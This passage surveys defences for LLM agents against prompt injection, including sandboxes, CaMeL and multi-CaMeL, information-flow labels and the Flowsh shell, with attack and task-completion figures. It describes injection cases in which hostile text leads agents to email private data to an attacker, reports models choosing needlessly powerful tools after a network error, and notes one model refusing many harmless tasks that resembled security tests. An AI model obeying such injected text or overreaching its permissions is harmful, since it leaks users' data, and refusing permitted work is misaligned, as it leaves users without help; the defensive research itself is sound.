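The easiest way to confine an agent is to put a boundary around all of it. A container gives the agent its own view of files and the network but shares the computer's kernel. A virtual machine gives it a separate kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Pirch and colleagues use the term "wrapper variants" for products that put such a boundary around an existing agent. Developers of these products take this approach because adding security to the agent's own code is difficult and error-prone, and virtualization spread for a similar reason.

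A wrapper can't separate the things inside it from each other. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, including the wrapped one, put trusted and untrusted data into the same model context. Like any local sandbox, a wrapper also has little control over what the agent does on remote services.

A separate account helps with remote services. A company can give an agent its own calendar account, share one calendar with it and close the account without locking out any employee. Parkinson and colleagues report that industry guidance recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, but they consider this hard to do well for a general-purpose agent. Permissions that cover all its tasks will often exceed what any one task needs.

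Grants for individual tools are more precise, but two safe permissions can still be dangerous together, as when an agent may both read a customer list and post to Slack. Parkinson and colleagues propose a limit on such combinations. A session could never have all three of the following:

- untrusted input
- sensitive data
- a way to send data out or change something

The limit would still apply after a permission expired, because what the model has read stays in its context. An agent that had opened a web page and read the user's budget could not then send email, even to the user's coworker. Parkinson and colleagues accept that this limit only approximates tracking the data itself.

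### Mandatory access control for tools

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies mandatory access control to agents. Its system, SEAgent, attaches fixed labels to every agent, tool and database. It records how information moves between them and checks each path against a policy that determines whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. In a smart home, for example, a policy could stop a guest's message from leading the agent to unlock the front door, while still letting the owner hear the message.

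SEAgent stopped every attack in two sets of standard tests and completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that puts each tool in its own compartment with its own model, reduced task success by up to 34%. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of tasks that used several tools.

Two of SEAgent's assumptions limit how far these results apply to connectors. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted supplier, so their results don't cover a calendar connector whose description is false. They also assume that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to, but in Yang and colleagues' study of tool choice, several models chose needlessly powerful tools after an ordinary network error.

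### Keeping untrusted text away from the model in charge

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tools but never receives web pages or emails. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the web pages and emails.

CaMeL, a 2025 system, makes this division stricter by having the privileged model write a short program before any untrusted text arrives. Suppose the user asks the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The program fetches the records, has the quarantined model summarize them and sends Julie the result. Malicious text in the records can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

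In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave this task to three cooperating agents that each used CaMeL. The lead agent put the summary into a written instruction for a notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole text, including a hostile line from the records, as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the text became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next.

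Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and blocks any instruction that depends on something a tool returned. Multics dealt with a related problem by keeping the caller's ring number attached to an address, so the address didn't gain authority when it reached an inner ring.

The researchers ran 949 attacks and 97 harmless tasks on each of five models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed: no CaMeL / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL |
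|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0% / 0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0% / 0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |

On average, attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL and to zero with multi-CaMeL. The older models lost most of their usefulness. Fable 5 lost less. It refused many harmless tasks, apparently because they resembled a security test, which partly explains why its figures are low throughout. It completed 91.1% of the remaining tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

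CaMeL kept GPT-5.5 from completing about a fifth of the tasks and brought no measurable security gain, because none of these attacks worked on the model even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. Because CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model's resistance, testing it against a fixed set of old attacks understates its value.

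Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to plan before seeing any data. If a file contains only a link to another file, the program can't open the link unless the model planned for that. The results show that hostile text couldn't add actions, but the researchers had turned off CaMeL's checks on where data may go, so the results don't show whether CaMeL can keep private data from leaking.

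### A labeled flow from a web page to an email

Information-flow labels track the data itself. Hegelich and colleagues label data for trust and sensitivity. *SPA* (2026), another design for protecting agents, uses the standard terms, integrity for trust and confidentiality for sensitivity. The model's context takes on the restrictions of everything the model has read.

If *i* is the integrity label and *R* is the set of people who may read the data, two labels combine like this:

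(*i*₁, *R*₁) + (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (untrusted if either is untrusted, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

Suppose Maya asks an agent to read a hotel's web page, compare the price with her team's travel budget, and email the result to her colleague Tom.

| What the model reads | Its label | The context's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's request | trusted, anyone may read | trusted, anyone may read |
| the hotel's web page | untrusted, anyone may read | untrusted, anyone may read |
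| the team's budget | trusted, only Maya and Tom may read | untrusted, only Maya and Tom may read |

The harness lets an email go out if the context is trusted or if every recipient is allowed to read the data. The email to Tom goes out because he is allowed to read the budget. If the web page contains hidden instructions to send the budget to a stranger, the harness doesn't need to recognize them as an attack to block the email. It blocks the email because the context is untrusted and the stranger isn't allowed to read the budget.

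The same rule can block something Maya wants. If she asks the agent to email the budget to an outside travel agent, the rule would allow it before the model opens the web page. Once the model has opened the page, the harness can't determine whether the idea came from Maya or the page, so she has to confirm it. The rule also permits some harm, because the agent could pass on a false price from the page to Tom.

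*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that reduces needless blocking. When a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable that the main model can't read. In Maya's case, a quarantined model could extract the price while the main context stayed trusted. The agent could then send the budget to the travel agent without asking, as long as the message left out the price. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also uses labels to relax the two-model design. Its second model may have tools, which the labels restrict only after that model has read untrusted data.

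The lists of who may read each file don't have to form a ranking. One file might be for Maya and Tom and another for Maya and her doctor, so neither list contains everyone on the other.

### Security gained and tasks lost with Flowsh

A shell command is harder to label than an email, because its text may not show which files it will open. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a shell that records the files each command opens and the sites it contacts, and combines their labels. The shell checks each network request before sending it, and keeps changes to files in a temporary layer until they pass the policy. It stores labels with the files, so text from a web page is still untrusted if the agent saves it and reads it the next day. This comes close to meeting the second condition, enforcement on every path, for whatever a command does on the user's computer.

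The researchers compared Flowsh with three fixed sandboxes on 17 office tasks, such as managing email and calendars, and ran each task three times. They also ran 19 attacks. Once hostile text reached the model, they let the attacker dictate everything the model produced, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded without approvals | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task |
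|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 100% | 94.1% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 7.7% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 0% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 0 |
| Flowsh | 0% | 58.8% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

With no person available to ask, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks that reached a model. The design should produce this result if its labels are correct, but the result is also consistent with attackers succeeding up to about 9% of the time. Flowsh completed more tasks than the strict sandbox but far fewer than the lax one.

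Nearly all the lost work came from tasks that combined untrusted and private data. Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 runs of those tasks without approvals, but all 24 runs of the others. A calendar connector falls into the difficult group because it combines strangers' invitations with the user's private events.

Approvals recovered most of the lost tasks, but the approver in the test was a program that never made a mistake, and real people would miss some attacks. They would have fewer prompts to read, though, and in 39 of 45 attack runs Flowsh's first request was about the attack itself. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether people make better decisions with these prompts.

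Flowsh is also slower. A shell command took 0.4 to 1.0 seconds, compared with less than 0.1 in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). These are modest increases for an agent that works unattended, but a programmer waiting for each command would notice the delay.

Configuration may be the larger obstacle. Someone has to decide which files are private, which websites to trust and who may receive what. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public collections by February 2026, and most users will not label even the few they install. *APPA* (2026) proposes marking results from unlabeled tools as "unknown" instead of guessing, so people can add labels gradually.

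Labels can also become too broad to be useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label. Flowsh gives each website a single label, so a trusted colleague's code on GitHub has the same label as a stranger's comment there. Finer labels would block less work but take more effort to assign and track.
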